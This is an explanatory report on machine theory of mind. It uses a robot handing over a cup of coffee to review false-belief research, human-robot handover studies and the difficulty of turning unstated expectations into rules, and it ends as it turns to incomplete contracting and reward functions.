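# Theory of mind in AI: how machines model what people expect and intend

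## What is theory of mind, and what does a request for coffee leave unsaid?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict or interpret their behavior. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics later borrowed the term and the tests. Their interest is largely practical, because people who ask for help say only a small part of what they want, and the helper has to infer the rest.

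Suppose a woman at her desk says to a robot, "Hand me that cup of coffee." She wants her own cup, not the colleague's cup next to it. She wants it kept upright and moved slowly enough that the coffee doesn't spill. The robot's gripper should leave the handle free for her fingers. The robot should let go once she has hold of the cup. If it lets go earlier, the cup falls, and if it waits much longer, she has to pull the cup away from it. Each of these is an unstated requirement, a condition the robot must meet to satisfy her even though she didn't mention it.

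The list can change even when the wording of the request doesn't. If the cup has a tight lid, tilting it matters less. If her right arm is in a sling, the handle should point the other way. Such facts about the situation, the object and the people make up the context of the request.

### The chimpanzee and the bananas

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and ...". They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly, and because a system of such inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They thought that purpose or intention is the state people impute most widely.

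Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach some bananas. In some tapes the bananas hung overhead or lay outside the bars. In others a box stood in his way, in one version with heavy cement blocks on it. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not give her hints. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the version with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff interpreted this to mean that Sarah saw the man as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them.

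Sarah had spent her life climbing on and reaching for things, so she might have been completing a familiar sequence without considering what the man wanted. Or she might have picked what she would have done in his place. Premack and Woodruff conceded that they could not tell from the experiment which account was right. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the later evidence and concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but that nobody had shown that they understand false beliefs. They called this a "perception–goal psychology", which falls short of the way humans understand others in terms of beliefs and desires.

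### The false-belief test

False beliefs matter so much because true ones make a poor test. As Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, explain with a remark from the psychologists Frith and Frith, a true belief coincides with reality, so a correct prediction might come from either. An observer who says that a man will look for his keys in the drawer, where they are, may have thought about the man or only about the keys. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sketched a way round this in his 1978 comment on Premack and Woodruff, and Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned it into an experiment with children in 1983. The best-known version of their story runs like this:

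1. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue box and leaves the room.
2. While he is away and cannot see, his mother moves the chocolate to the green box.
3. Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate.
4. The experimenter asks the child who has watched all this where Maxi will look.

The child knows that the chocolate is in the green box. To answer "blue", she has to distinguish where it is from where Maxi thinks it is, and base her prediction on Maxi's belief.

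Wimmer and Perner's abstract, available in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, gives the results for two such stories. No child aged three to four pointed to the right place in both, but 57% of those aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains few of the four-to-six-year-olds' errors, since they had lost track of where the object started in only about 20% of them. The stories then continued with the character wanting either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Children who had got his belief right also worked out, 85% of the time, that his mistake would lead him to send the rival to where the object really was and the friend to where it was not.

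Researchers today mostly use a simpler version, in which Sally leaves an object and Anne moves it. Bloom and German (2000) trace it to Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, who adapted the task in 1985 for children with autism. They also point out that the child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen Anne move the object, and remember both locations. A child may therefore fail the test despite understanding that beliefs can be false.

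Passing the test is ambiguous too, which is a more awkward problem. A child might reason that Maxi cannot see into the boxes, so he does not know where the chocolate is, so he will get it wrong. With two boxes, getting it wrong means going to the empty one, which happens to be the correct answer in Maxi's story. To expose this shortcut, the experimenter tells the story again but has the mother leave the chocolate where it is. Maxi should now go straight to it. Medical Xpress (2021) described experiments in which young children say he will go to the other box, and quoted the researcher Fabricius, who takes the results as evidence that children do not grasp mental representation until they are six or seven. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) treat such findings as a puzzle, since they seem paradoxical and appear to favour the sceptics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the more usual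 view, that children the world over come to understand false beliefs in the preschool years. Whoever is right about four-year-olds, cases in which the shortcut and real understanding give different answers are a good way to test machines too.

### Belief, desire, intention, expectation

Back at the desk, the woman's *belief* is what she takes to be true: that the cup on the left is hers, that there is still coffee in it. Beliefs can be wrong. Her *desire* is what she would like, say a drink of coffee and a dry keyboard. Her *intention* is what she is trying to bring about, including how she wants it done: to drink this coffee now, at this desk, taking the cup by the handle. Desire and intention often part company. She may want a third cup and have no intention of drinking it, because she would like to sleep tonight. (Philosophers also use "intentionality", for the way in which a mental state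 is about something. Beliefs and desires have that property as much as intentions do.)

*Expectation* can mean either what a person predicts will happen or what she thinks should happen. If the robot spilled the coffee yesterday and the day before, she may well predict that it will spill again, but she still thinks it shouldn't. A system that learned only her predictions would correctly conclude that spilling is normal here, but it wouldn't learn that she objects to it.

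In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) separates these two kinds of expectation, "empirical" and "normative", and treats each as a condition for a social norm to exist. Her subject is narrower, since she asks how people come to follow rules that others also follow, but one of her observations applies to the coffee request. People mostly follow such rules by default, when something in the situation cues them, and become aware of the beliefs and desires behind a rule only when somebody breaks it. This is probably the best explanation of why the request is so short. The woman may not have thought of her unstated requirements until the cup arrives at a tilt.

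Attributions can also nest. "She believes the coffee has cooled" is first-order because it ascribes to her a belief about the world. "She believes the robot knows the coffee is hot" is second-order because it ascribes to her a belief about what another party knows. If she believes that, she will expect the robot to warn her and take its silence to mean that the cup is safe. Similarly, if she thinks the robot means to hold the cup until she pulls, she will not yet have closed her grip.

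Premack and Woodruff set such embedded attributions aside as too hard for an ape, and guessed that people grow uncomfortable at about four levels. Children reach the second level later than the first. In *Mental files theory of mind*, experimenters moved a marble while a character called Max was away, then asked children where Max would say it was (a first-order question) and whether he would claim to know where it was (a second-order question). Of 129 children, 27 failed the first-order question both times, and their average age was four and a quarter. Another 70 passed it at least once but failed the second-order question both times. The remaining 32, with an average age just over six, managed both levels.

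### Does the upright cup need a theory of mind?

In an ordinary handover, a robot with the fixed rule "keep cups upright" would carry the coffee well without representing anything about the woman. So a level cup is no evidence of a theory of mind, any more than one correct answer about Maxi is. Only in less ordinary cases would a robot following the rule act differently from one with a model of the person.

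Suppose the cup is empty and she is standing at the open dishwasher. A machine following the rule brings the cup upright, at the pace it would use for a full one, and she turns it over herself, which does no harm. Limiting the rule to cups with liquid in them would fix this case, but it would fail if she were standing there with a fresh pot of coffee, because she would then want the same empty cup upright. The right way to hand her the cup depends on what she is about to do with it.

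Suppose she poured her coffee an hour ago and went to a meeting. While she was out, a colleague threw the cold coffee away and refilled the cup. She comes back, asks for it, and gets ready to take a large mouthful. A robot following the rule keeps the cup level but hands her a scalding drink. Like Maxi, she has a false belief because something changed while she was away, but hers is about temperature rather than location, and it is harder to predict. The robot could predict Maxi's belief by assuming that people think things are as they last saw them. That assumption fails here because she last saw the coffee hot, and she thinks it has cooled because she knows that coffee cools. To foresee the accident, the robot has to combine what she saw, what she missed and what she would conclude. A rule to warn everybody about every cup would also work here, but it would mean warning people who had just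 poured the coffee themselves, and they would soon stop listening.

Suppose a woman asks a robot to hand her a coffee when she has a laptop in one hand and a phone in the other. A robot that keeps the cup upright and releases it only when she has hold of it will keep holding it out, because she has no free hand. She wants the coffee on the desk, within reach, even though she said "hand me". But if she is already putting the phone down, she wants the robot to wait a second.

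These cases require different parts of theory of mind. The dishwasher and the full hands require understanding what she is trying to do and what she can do, and the perception–goal psychology that Call and Tomasello credit to chimpanzees might be enough for both. But a robot with only that psychology would still let her burn her mouth. Children also master the parts of theory of mind at different times. The Open Encyclopedia describes a sequence found in North American and European preschoolers, who learn first that people want different things, then that people believe different things, may not know something, may believe something false, and finally may hide what they feel. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differing beliefs. The last step matters for robots too, because somebody who says "thanks, lovely" over a half-spilled cup is not giving honest feedback.

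An engineer could handle each case by adding another rule, and a long enough list of rules would match a model of the person on every case in the list. Premack and Woodruff faced the same objection from associationism, the view that Sarah had merely learned which events go together. Their answer still seems right. Learned associations work in familiar situations, for people as well as apes, but fail in new ones, where a theory can still generate a prediction. Thellman and Ziemke add a useful test for when to describe a machine in mental terms. Someone can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 73 degrees, but this adds nothing to the mechanical explanation. With a chess computer, Dennett argued, there is practically no other way to predict the next move. Thellman and Ziemke are writing about people who predict machines, but the test works just as well for machines that predict people.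 A model of the woman is worth having where it predicts her better than the rule does.

### What it means to say that a machine has one

In this report, "has a theory of mind" describes what a system can do. It does not imply that the system is conscious or has a mind of its own. Thellman and Ziemke similarly separate the question of whether robots really have minds from the question of whether mental terms help to predict behaviour.

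Even so, the term is contested. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) polled a panel of specialists and recommended calling the general ability "mentalizing" and keeping "theory of mind" for cases where people exercise it by using everyday knowledge about how minds work. About 80% of the panel accepted the narrower definition, and no term in the survey had unanimous support. Computer scientists still largely use the broad sense. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), for example, define theory of mind in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* as the ability to attribute mental states to others. According to Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, the field has kept building partial models without ever rigorously defining what they model.

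In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) argue that social robotics should drop the concept of theory of mind. They argue that the concept is circular because psychologists built it on the assumption that autistic people lack something, then used tests such as Sally and Anne to confirm the lack. They also cite evidence that when autistic people improve on false-belief tasks, their parents and teachers do not rate their social adjustment any higher. This is a strong argument against treating one pass or fail as a measure of social ability, and against building robots around a single idea of how a normal person behaves. But whatever researchers call the ability, a robot that takes no account of what the woman believes will still hand her the hot cup.

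### Some tools for later

Engineers often tell a machine what to aim for with a *reward function*, a numerical score for outcomes or behaviour that they build or train the system to maximise. Suppose a designer awards 10 points when the cup arrives and deducts half a point for each second. A two-second swing of the arm scores 9 and a careful six-second carry scores 7, so the robot swings. The designer then also deducts 20 points for a spill. If the swing spills three times in ten and the careful carry once in a hundred, their average scores become 3 and 6.8, so the robot switches to the careful carry, although only the reward function has changed.

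Researchers apply the same idea to people, and model them as choosing the action whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks. Mao and colleagues note that this model is weak because people act with limited information, time and reasoning ability.

*Bayes' rule* is a formula for revising a belief based on evidence. The new probability of each possible explanation is its earlier probability times the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, divided by the total of these products over all the explanations, or P(explanation | evidence) = P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(evidence). For example, the robot might start with a 30% probability that the woman thinks the coffee has cooled. She then reaches for the bare side of the cup instead of the handle, which people do 80% of the time when they think a cup is cool and 20% of the time when they think it is hot (these figures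 are also invented). The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for cool and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for hot, so the probability that she thinks the coffee has cooled rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. This roughly doubles the robot's estimate of the probability that she is about to burn herself. Cuzzolin calls Bayesian methods the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in machine theory of mind, and roboticists have built systems that estimate a human partner's beliefs.

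Two kinds of neural network, a program that learns from examples, now do much of the work that designers once did by hand. A *language model* learns to predict what comes next from a large amount of text, and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers now give these models the same stories that Wimmer and Perner gave to children. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and an instruction such as "hand me that cup of coffee", and outputs movements for a robot's arm. In their basic form, neither has a separate place where an engineer could look up what the woman believes about her coffee.

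## How do people expect objects, and other people, to be handled?

Much of the evidence comes from laboratories furnished as kitchens, where researchers watched people hand things to each other or to a robot. People hand things over so routinely that they can't easily say afterwards how they did it, as Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (2011) point out in *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations*. So researchers film people, track their hands, or let them adjust a robot until they are satisfied. Filming shows what people usually do, which suggests what a receiver will predict. But habits don't always match preferences, so researchers have to ask receivers what they think the giver ought to do.

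### How people pass things to each other

*Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) divides a handover into three physical phases: the giver approaches with the object, the partners reach, and the object passes from one hand to the other. Meanwhile, the two people have to agree on what they are passing, when and where. A woman who asks for her coffee settles the "what" at the start. A man handing out flyers has already finished reaching by the time a passer-by agrees to take one by reaching back. A mechanic under a car can't see his assistant, so he holds out an open hand, and the assistant has to place the wrench in it ready to use. When a line of people passes buckets to a fire, the rhythm sets the timing, and nobody worries about personal space.

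In *Predictability or Adaptivity?*, Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues (2011) describe a small study in which they filmed five pairs of people in an eat-in kitchen. One partner played a carer and fetched ten household objects, including a cup and a glass of water on a tray, while the other sat reading a magazine or stood packing a box. They then swapped roles, for a total of 40 handovers per pair. Givers carried the objects with both hands 66% of the time although nothing was heavy, perhaps because they were acting as carers. In all but six of the 123 two-handed carries, they took one hand away just before they stopped in front of the receiver and held the object out with the other. Givers often began to reach while still walking, but not if the receiver wasn't paying attention.

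In 58% of the handovers, the giver came close and moved the object to the receiver's hand. In another 34%, the giver held the object out from farther away and the receiver reached for it. In 7%, the receiver held out a grasping hand without looking up, and the giver put the object into it. Receivers made grasping gestures more often for the cup, the pens and the tray than for the other objects. Lee and colleagues think they were reassuring the giver, since these objects are more of a problem if dropped. If so, givers have expectations too, and someone holding a full cup wants to see a hand ready for it before letting go.

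Strabala and colleagues also report on 27 pairs of people who put away groceries and packed a picnic basket. They labelled each person's position and gaze ten times a second, and trained a decision tree (a program that sorts cases through a series of simple tests) to predict when somebody was about to reach. It correctly predicted 82% of the reaches in data it had not trained on. So people often agree on a handover before either of them moves a hand.

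Strabala and colleagues cite grip-force measurements by Chan and colleagues suggesting that, during a handover, the giver is responsible for the object's safety while the receiver decides when it changes hands. When a robot takes part, Koene, Remazeilles and colleagues found that the timing of its response affected users' ratings of handovers more than its spatial precision did.

Lee and colleagues also filmed eight dog handlers, whose trained dogs made 32 deliveries. Under the protocol, the dog brings a dumbbell to the handler, holding it by the middle, and keeps hold of it until the handler gives the command to release. A handler who knows the routine can fit in with it, so the dog does not have to work out whether she is busy. The researchers drew on their observations of both dogs and people to propose two robot designs. The fixed design carries every object the same way and waits for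 a spoken command. The adaptive design pauses if the receiver is busy, turns the object to suit her, and puts it on the table if she can't take it. The researchers did not test the designs against each other, but the fixed one would appeal to people who would rather learn one routine than guess what a robot will do next.

### Which way up, and where the handle goes

Cakmak and colleagues asked ten people to pose a simulated robot, using sliders to set the object's position and rotation and the robot's distance and grip. For each of five objects (a bottle, a mug, a notebook, a plate and a shaker), they made four poses they considered good for a handover and four bad ones. The participants then chose between 61 pairs of pictures. When only one picture showed the object in its default orientation, the way people usually see it, they picked it 84% of the time. For the mug, the default was upright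 with the handle on the right. They also preferred the object high rather than low (86%) and near rather than far (74%), and the robot's arm stretched out (92%).

The researchers then compared two ways of choosing a pose on HERB, a real robot with two arms. The planning method used a jointed model of a human body and looked for the object position that gave this body the most ways to take the object, regardless of how good each way was. The learning method used the poses that people had made with the sliders. It scored each new pose by dividing its average similarity to the good examples by its average similarity to the bad ones, then picked the highest-scoring pose.

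Ten right-handed people took each object from HERB in both poses. They liked the learned pose better in 62% of the comparisons and found it more natural in 64%, but found it easier to take the object from in only 54%. These results are suggestive at best, since the one for liking could easily be chance (p = .09) and the one for naturalness is borderline (p = .05). The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because the test treated the 50 answers to each question as independent when each person had given five of them. The planned poses did better in the videos, where people bent down, stepped forward or fully stretched their arm 28 times, compared with 36 times for the learned poses.

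The mug was an exception. The planner had HERB hold it facing down with the handle towards the person, because a hand could grip it comfortably that way. Some people turned it upright as they took it. Eight of the ten preferred the learned pose, which was also easier to take. They bent, stepped or stretched once for the learned pose, compared with five times for the planned one. The planner modelled the human arm but not the mug's contents, so it would have spilled the drink from a full mug.

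An upright cup still leaves open where the giver should hold it. Cini, Ortenzi and colleagues (2019), in *On the choice of grasp type and location*, studied this with 17 pairs of people and 17 objects. One partner picked up each object to place it on a box, and again to do something specific to the object. The same person also passed it to the other partner, who did the same two tasks. Nobody could use both hands or shift the object within one hand. Two of the objects, a key and a screwdriver, had a clear handle, and the researchers counted how often the first partner held it:

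| What the first partner was doing | Key | Screwdriver |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the object on the box | 45.1% | 100% |
| Using the object | 100% | 100% |
| Passing it to somebody who would place it on the box | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| Passing it to somebody who would use it | 5.9% | 21.6% |

The givers left the key's handle free when the receiver was going to need it, but held the key by the handle most of the time when the receiver only had to put it down, so they were not following a rule to leave handles free. Across all the objects, they used more fingertip grips in handovers (73.6%) than when they handled the objects alone (50.9%), which leaves more of the surface for the receiver's hand. The receivers could then grip the objects much as people do when they pick them up for themselves.

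But the givers already knew the tasks, because they did them too, so the experiment doesn't show that people can infer a purpose they haven't been told. The ban on shifting the object also made a blocked handle a bigger problem than it would be at home. In Lee and colleagues' kitchen, where receivers could adjust their grip, givers turned the object to suit the receiver in only 30% of handovers of a newspaper, book, cup or pot, so people seem to offer the handle when the receiver needs it.

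Ownership may matter too. *How we handle objects depends on who owns them* (Medical Xpress, 2016) describes research by Constable and colleagues, who found that ownership influences how much people do to make a partner's next movement easier. This is one more reason for the robot to identify which of the two cups on the desk is hers.

### Full cups and empty cups

People also adjust their speed to what they are carrying. In *Expressing and Inferring Action Carefulness in Human-to-Robot Handovers*, Lastrico, Duarte and colleagues (2023) asked whether a robot could tell from a person's speed if a cup was full or empty, and whether people would benefit if the robot adjusted its own speed in the same way.

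Fifteen right-handed people, with an average age of about 27, stood at a table with four identical plastic cups, two empty and two filled almost to the brim with water. They passed the cups one by one to a robot arm, which poured any water into a bucket and dropped the cup into a drawer. Each person did three blocks of four cups with one version of the robot and three with another. Nobody dropped a cup or spilled anything in the 360 handovers.

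People took 2.3 seconds on average to carry a full cup to the robot and 1.6 seconds to carry an empty one, and their top speed was about 0.28 metres per second lower with the full cup. They were also slower, by about 0.20 metres per second, while reaching for a full cup. Lastrico and colleagues had not seen this slower reach before. They suggest that it might come from standing up, or from people making their movements easier to read when they have a partner. The participants never moved the cups without a partner, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

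The classifier in this experiment used only the movement of the wrist. The researchers had trained it on handovers between people, where it learned one pattern for careful movements and one for movements that were not careful. Each pattern describes how the wrist's speed changes with its distance from the point of transfer. The classifier starts at 50% for each pattern and shifts towards the one that fits better until one reaches 100%. While people were carrying the cups, it classified 79% of the full ones as careful and 60% of the empty ones as not careful. It did worse on the reaching movements. When it was right about a full cup, it nearly always reached its final classification within about 1.3 seconds, which would give a robot roughly a second to prepare.

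The classifier was more accurate for full cups (79%) than for empty ones (60%) because people have to carry a full cup carefully, and some carry an empty one carefully too. Half the cups in the experiment were full, so by Bayes' rule, if the classifier's output is "careful", the probability that the cup is full is 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.40), or about 66%. If the output is "not careful", the probability that the cup is empty is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.21), or about 74%. Both are better than chance, but neither is high enough to justify a robot handling the cup carelessly.

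It is also unclear whether the classifier detects a full cup or a person's belief that the cup is full. People carry a cup carefully because they *believe* it is full, and these participants could see the water, so their beliefs were always right. Somebody who wrongly thought a lidded mug was full would presumably carry it carefully too. In that case, the classifier would mislead a robot about the mug's contents but still give it useful information about what the person believes.

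The researchers set the robot's speed based on what they knew was in the cup, rather than letting the classifier control the robot, because a single mistake could have spilled the water. The neutral version moved at one constant speed, slow enough not to spill. The expressive version moved carefully with full cups and briskly with empty ones, using speed profiles from a neural network that had learned to generate human-like movements.

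To measure how smoothly people worked with each version, Lastrico and colleagues timed each block of four cups and subtracted the time the robot spent dealing with the cups it had received. The person's share of the time fell about 10%, from 49.5 seconds with the neutral robot to 44.4 seconds with the expressive one. From the videos, the researchers had the impression that people paused less between cups. That may be because the movements were easier to follow. But a robot that takes longer over a full cup also gives the person more time to get ready for the next one, which could explain some of the reduction.

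The participants reported no clear overall preference. They found the expressive robot more efficient with empty cups, but with full ones they leaned towards the neutral robot, which was faster there. Twelve of the fifteen noticed some difference between the two versions, but only seven attributed it to speed. Others mentioned the pouring angle or grip strength, which had not changed. In the questionnaires, they were more inclined to call the neutral robot too slow and less inclined to say that it would act consistently, even though it never changed its speed. With fifteen people and so many questions, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, people may judge a robot's consistency by whether its behaviour fits the cup rather than whether it treats every cup alike.

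### How people expect to be approached and touched

In the cup experiment, people brought the cups to the robot, but a robot that delivers coffee has to come to the person. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how people want a robot to approach them with an object. In a laboratory with a working kitchen, a robot arm on an overhead rail brought nine objects to each of 48 participants. The participants set its speed and stopping distance with sliders and repeated the approach until they felt comfortable. An earlier online survey had scored how dangerous each object seems when a robot handles it, from 0 to 100. The sponge scored 7, the coffee cup 35 and the chef's knife 71.

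People wanted the robot to bring more dangerous objects more slowly and to stop farther away. Oechsner and colleagues fitted straight lines to the choices:

- preferred speed in centimetres per second = 73.3 − 0.105 × danger score
- preferred distance in centimetres = 15.2 + 0.144 × danger score

For the coffee cup, this gives a speed of about 70 centimetres per second and a distance of about 20 centimetres. For the knife, it gives about 66 and 25. The differences are small, perhaps partly because legal limits on robot speeds kept the researchers from offering speeds above 76 centimetres per second. For moderately dangerous objects, such as the cup, people chose a significantly lower speed than for harmless ones, but not a significantly greater distance. They pressed a button on the arm instead of taking the objects, so nobody risked a spill. A cup full of hot coffee would probably need a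 higher score than the survey's "coffee cup".

Even 20 centimetres is very close. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who introduced the study of personal space, classed anything under 45 centimetres as intimate. People evidently tolerate a robot that close when it is bringing them something. They wanted the robot to approach slightly more slowly and stop slightly farther away when its gripper was empty than when it held a harmless object such as a sponge. Several participants reacted to what the open gripper seemed to be for, saying it "looks a bit like it's going to choke you."

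Strabala and colleagues had five people hand objects to the robot HERB while they worked on a computer task. In one version, HERB planned a path to where it had seen the object, and it sometimes reached too far and pushed the person's hand back, which people found uncomfortable. They felt safer with a version that followed the object as it moved and slowed down near the hand. They also wanted HERB to take a predictable path and to be quick without being abrupt, complaining that handovers between people are faster.

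Sometimes a robot's whole task is to touch a person. Chen, King, Thomaz and Kemp (2011) had a robotic nurse touch and wipe the forearms of 56 people. The robot moved in the same way each time, but it told some people that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. People responded more favourably when they thought it was cleaning. Since the motion was the same, the difference came from the intention people attributed to the robot, and better control of the arm would not have removed it. The result doesn't show that people always prefer practical touch, because they may find it odd for a machine to offer comfort and might respond differently to a human nurse.

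People who need physical help are a major reason for building such robots, but they hardly appear in these handover studies. Cini and colleagues' participants were all healthy. Wiederhold, Megyeri and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the participants in their *Markerless Multimodal Human-Object-Human Handover Dataset with Large Object Count* covered a narrow range of ages and abilities. Strabala and colleagues do treat a patient's limited reach as part of the context, which a carer knows from earlier handovers. Several of the preferences above would be wrong for such a patient. An object held high may be out of her reach. If her grip is weak, she may be able to pull on the cup but not hold it, and a robot that lets go when it detects the pull will spill the coffee on her.

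Feeding changes the task further, because the receiver takes the food with her mouth and can't adjust her grip if the spoon arrives at a bad angle. She also needs the robot to wait while she swallows or finishes a sentence. In dressing, the robot moves her arm as well as the sleeve, and a pull that would straighten the cloth could hurt a stiff shoulder. She may want to do the buttons herself, however long it takes. Many wheelchair users regard the chair as part of their personal space. A robot can reasonably nudge an empty office chair aside to reach a desk, but doing the same to an occupied wheelchair means shoving the person in it. Besides physical mistakes such as spilling coffee, the robot can fail in these tasks by taking over something the person wanted to decide or do herself.

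### Where people disagree

Even the two people in a handover may experience it differently, and a giver's own comfort is a poor guide to the receiver's. Wiederhold and colleagues recorded 2,720 handovers, in which 20 pairs of people passed each other mugs, tools, toys and other things from a set of 136 objects. They did not ask the givers to be considerate. After each handover, both partners rated their own comfort on a seven-point scale, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.38. The researchers call this high, but squaring it shows that one partner's comfort accounts for only around 14% of the variation in the other's. Most ratings were towards the comfortable end, so this doesn't mean that the pairs often clashed, and a correlation tends to be lower when the ratings vary little.

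*Studying How Object Handoff Orientations Relate to Subject Preferences on Handover* (2023) describes an experiment that directly examined such disagreement, with 204 objects and 32 people in 96 pairings. After each handover, both partners rated their comfort and said whether they agreed with its location. The receiver then demonstrated how she would have preferred to get the object. This demonstration is valuable for anybody who trains robots on recordings of people, because a robot that learns only from what givers do will pick up their habits, including those that receivers merely tolerate.

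Individuals also differ, though more on some points than on others. The good poses that Cakmak and colleagues collected were so similar that the researchers speak of a common understanding, at least among ten people. But when HERB handed over the notebook, four people preferred the learned pose and six the planned one. One woman said the planned pose suited the way she naturally turns her hand. The planner's human model was 162 centimetres tall, while the participants averaged 175.5, and one participant of 192 centimetres had to bend for every object. Oechsner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred a robot to stay anywhere from 30 to 173 centimetres away, depending partly on the robot and the task. Their own formulas describe an average over participants who were mostly young and had university degrees. A robot can start from such an average before it has learned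 what a particular person likes.

Culture is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared one culture with another. Strabala and colleagues list as a limitation that they ran all their studies in the United States. The givers in those studies took one hand off the object just before they offered it. In Korea, where people use both hands to give something respectfully, the same movement could look careless, particularly if the receiver is older. As early as 2004, Kim, Park, Hwang and Lee published three ways for a two-armed household robot to hand things over according to etiquette.

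So there is no single human expectation that an engineer could measure and build into every robot. Hardly anybody wants a full cup tilted, so a robot can safely assume that a stranger doesn't. The best speed and distance vary more, but a wrong guess usually causes only a moment's discomfort. The right place for the handle depends on what the receiver is about to do and which hand they will use. Putting the handle on the right would have suited most of the right-handed people who took a mug from HERB, but not the woman with her right arm in a sling.

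## Why is it hard to write these expectations down as rules?

Nearly everybody wants a full cup kept level, so an engineer might write that down as a rule for a robot. The engineer could add rules about the handle and when to let go, and continue until the list covered everything a person would expect. People tried to write such lists long before any robot could carry coffee. They ran into several different problems, and solving one often leaves the others unsolved.

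### Conditions nobody thought to list

In 1960 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would represent common sense as sentences of logic and decide what to do by deduction. *Circumscription* describes how he immediately ran into what he called the qualification problem. A rule for crossing a river by rowboat has to require oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Adding enough of these conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anybody can still think of another one.

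McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A man who hears the puzzle suggests walking to a bridge upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If the puzzler excludes bridges, the man proposes a helicopter. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The coffee request depends on similar unstated assumptions, including that the cup's handle isn't cracked, that nobody has dropped a cigarette end into the coffee, and that the woman hasn't just put on hand cream.

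McCarthy's answer was to stop listing. His program would assume that an action works unless something prevents it, and that nothing prevents it except what the known facts require. He called this *circumscription*. Let A be the robot's facts and P the property of preventing the handover. Then for any other property Φ,

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Here A(Φ) means the same facts with Φ in place of P. If a narrower property Φ fits the facts equally well, the formula lets the robot conclude that P covers nothing beyond Φ. If the only obstacle the facts require is a cracked handle, the robot concludes that there are no others. If the facts require no obstacle, it carries the cup. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, so a robot that learns about the woman's sling can withdraw its conclusion that the usual handover will do.

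This resolves the problem of the man and his sea monster, and people do seem to reason in roughly this way. But McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. By convention, a puzzle leaves out nothing important, but no such convention covers a desk in an office. A robot whose facts don't connect slings with handles will see the sling and still conclude that nothing is in the way. The engineer no longer has to list everything that must go right, but he still has to supply the exceptions.

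Probabilities don't remove the difficulty either. McCarthy points out that people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of sea monsters, so they have nothing yet to assign a probability to. Likewise, the Bayesian calculation about the cooled coffee could only compare explanations that somebody had already thought of.

### What counts as doing what she asked

McCarthy worried about how many conditions there are. The philosopher John Searle raised a doubt about the words an engineer would use to state them. In *Literal meaning* (1978), he argued that even a plain sentence, used literally, applies to the world only against background assumptions that it doesn't express.

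Searle's best examples are orders. In *The Background of Meaning* (1980), he imagines one person who is told to "cut the grass" and stabs it with a knife, and another who is told to "cut the cake" and runs it over with a lawnmower. Neither has obeyed, although "cut" isn't ambiguous and nobody was speaking figuratively. In a later example, a customer orders a steak with fried potatoes and takes it for granted that the waiter won't deliver it to his house, set it in concrete or stuff it into his pockets.

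*The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) explains why we can't write down all the assumptions behind an instruction. They have no definite number, and each sentence that spells one out depends on further assumptions. They also vary with the setting. At a firm that sells turf in strips, a boss who says "cut the grass" might mean slicing up the lawn.

The rule "keep the cup upright" has the same problem. When the robot brakes hard, coffee will spill from an upright cup, so the robot has to tilt it slightly. The engineer might add "so that nothing spills", but then he has to say whether a drop in the saucer counts as a spill.

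Searle himself had once defended the principle that speakers can say whatever they can mean. He denied that his later view contradicted it, though Recanati argues that on the most natural reading it does. Other philosophers accept only part of Searle's case. *Two kinds of knowledge about truth conditions*, for example, defends the view that a person can know what claim a speaker has made without any background know-how. That may be right about language, but a robot could understand "cut the cake" in this thin sense and still fetch the lawnmower.

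Engineers have a better answer, which is to set numerical limits. A sensor can check "tilt below ten degrees" without interpreting anything, so the rule needs no further explanation. But the limit stays the same even when it doesn't serve its purpose. Ten degrees is too much for a cup filled to the brim and needlessly strict for an empty one.

### Gaps that custom and the courts fill

People give each other incomplete instructions all the time and mostly get what they wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward function to a contract to explain why.

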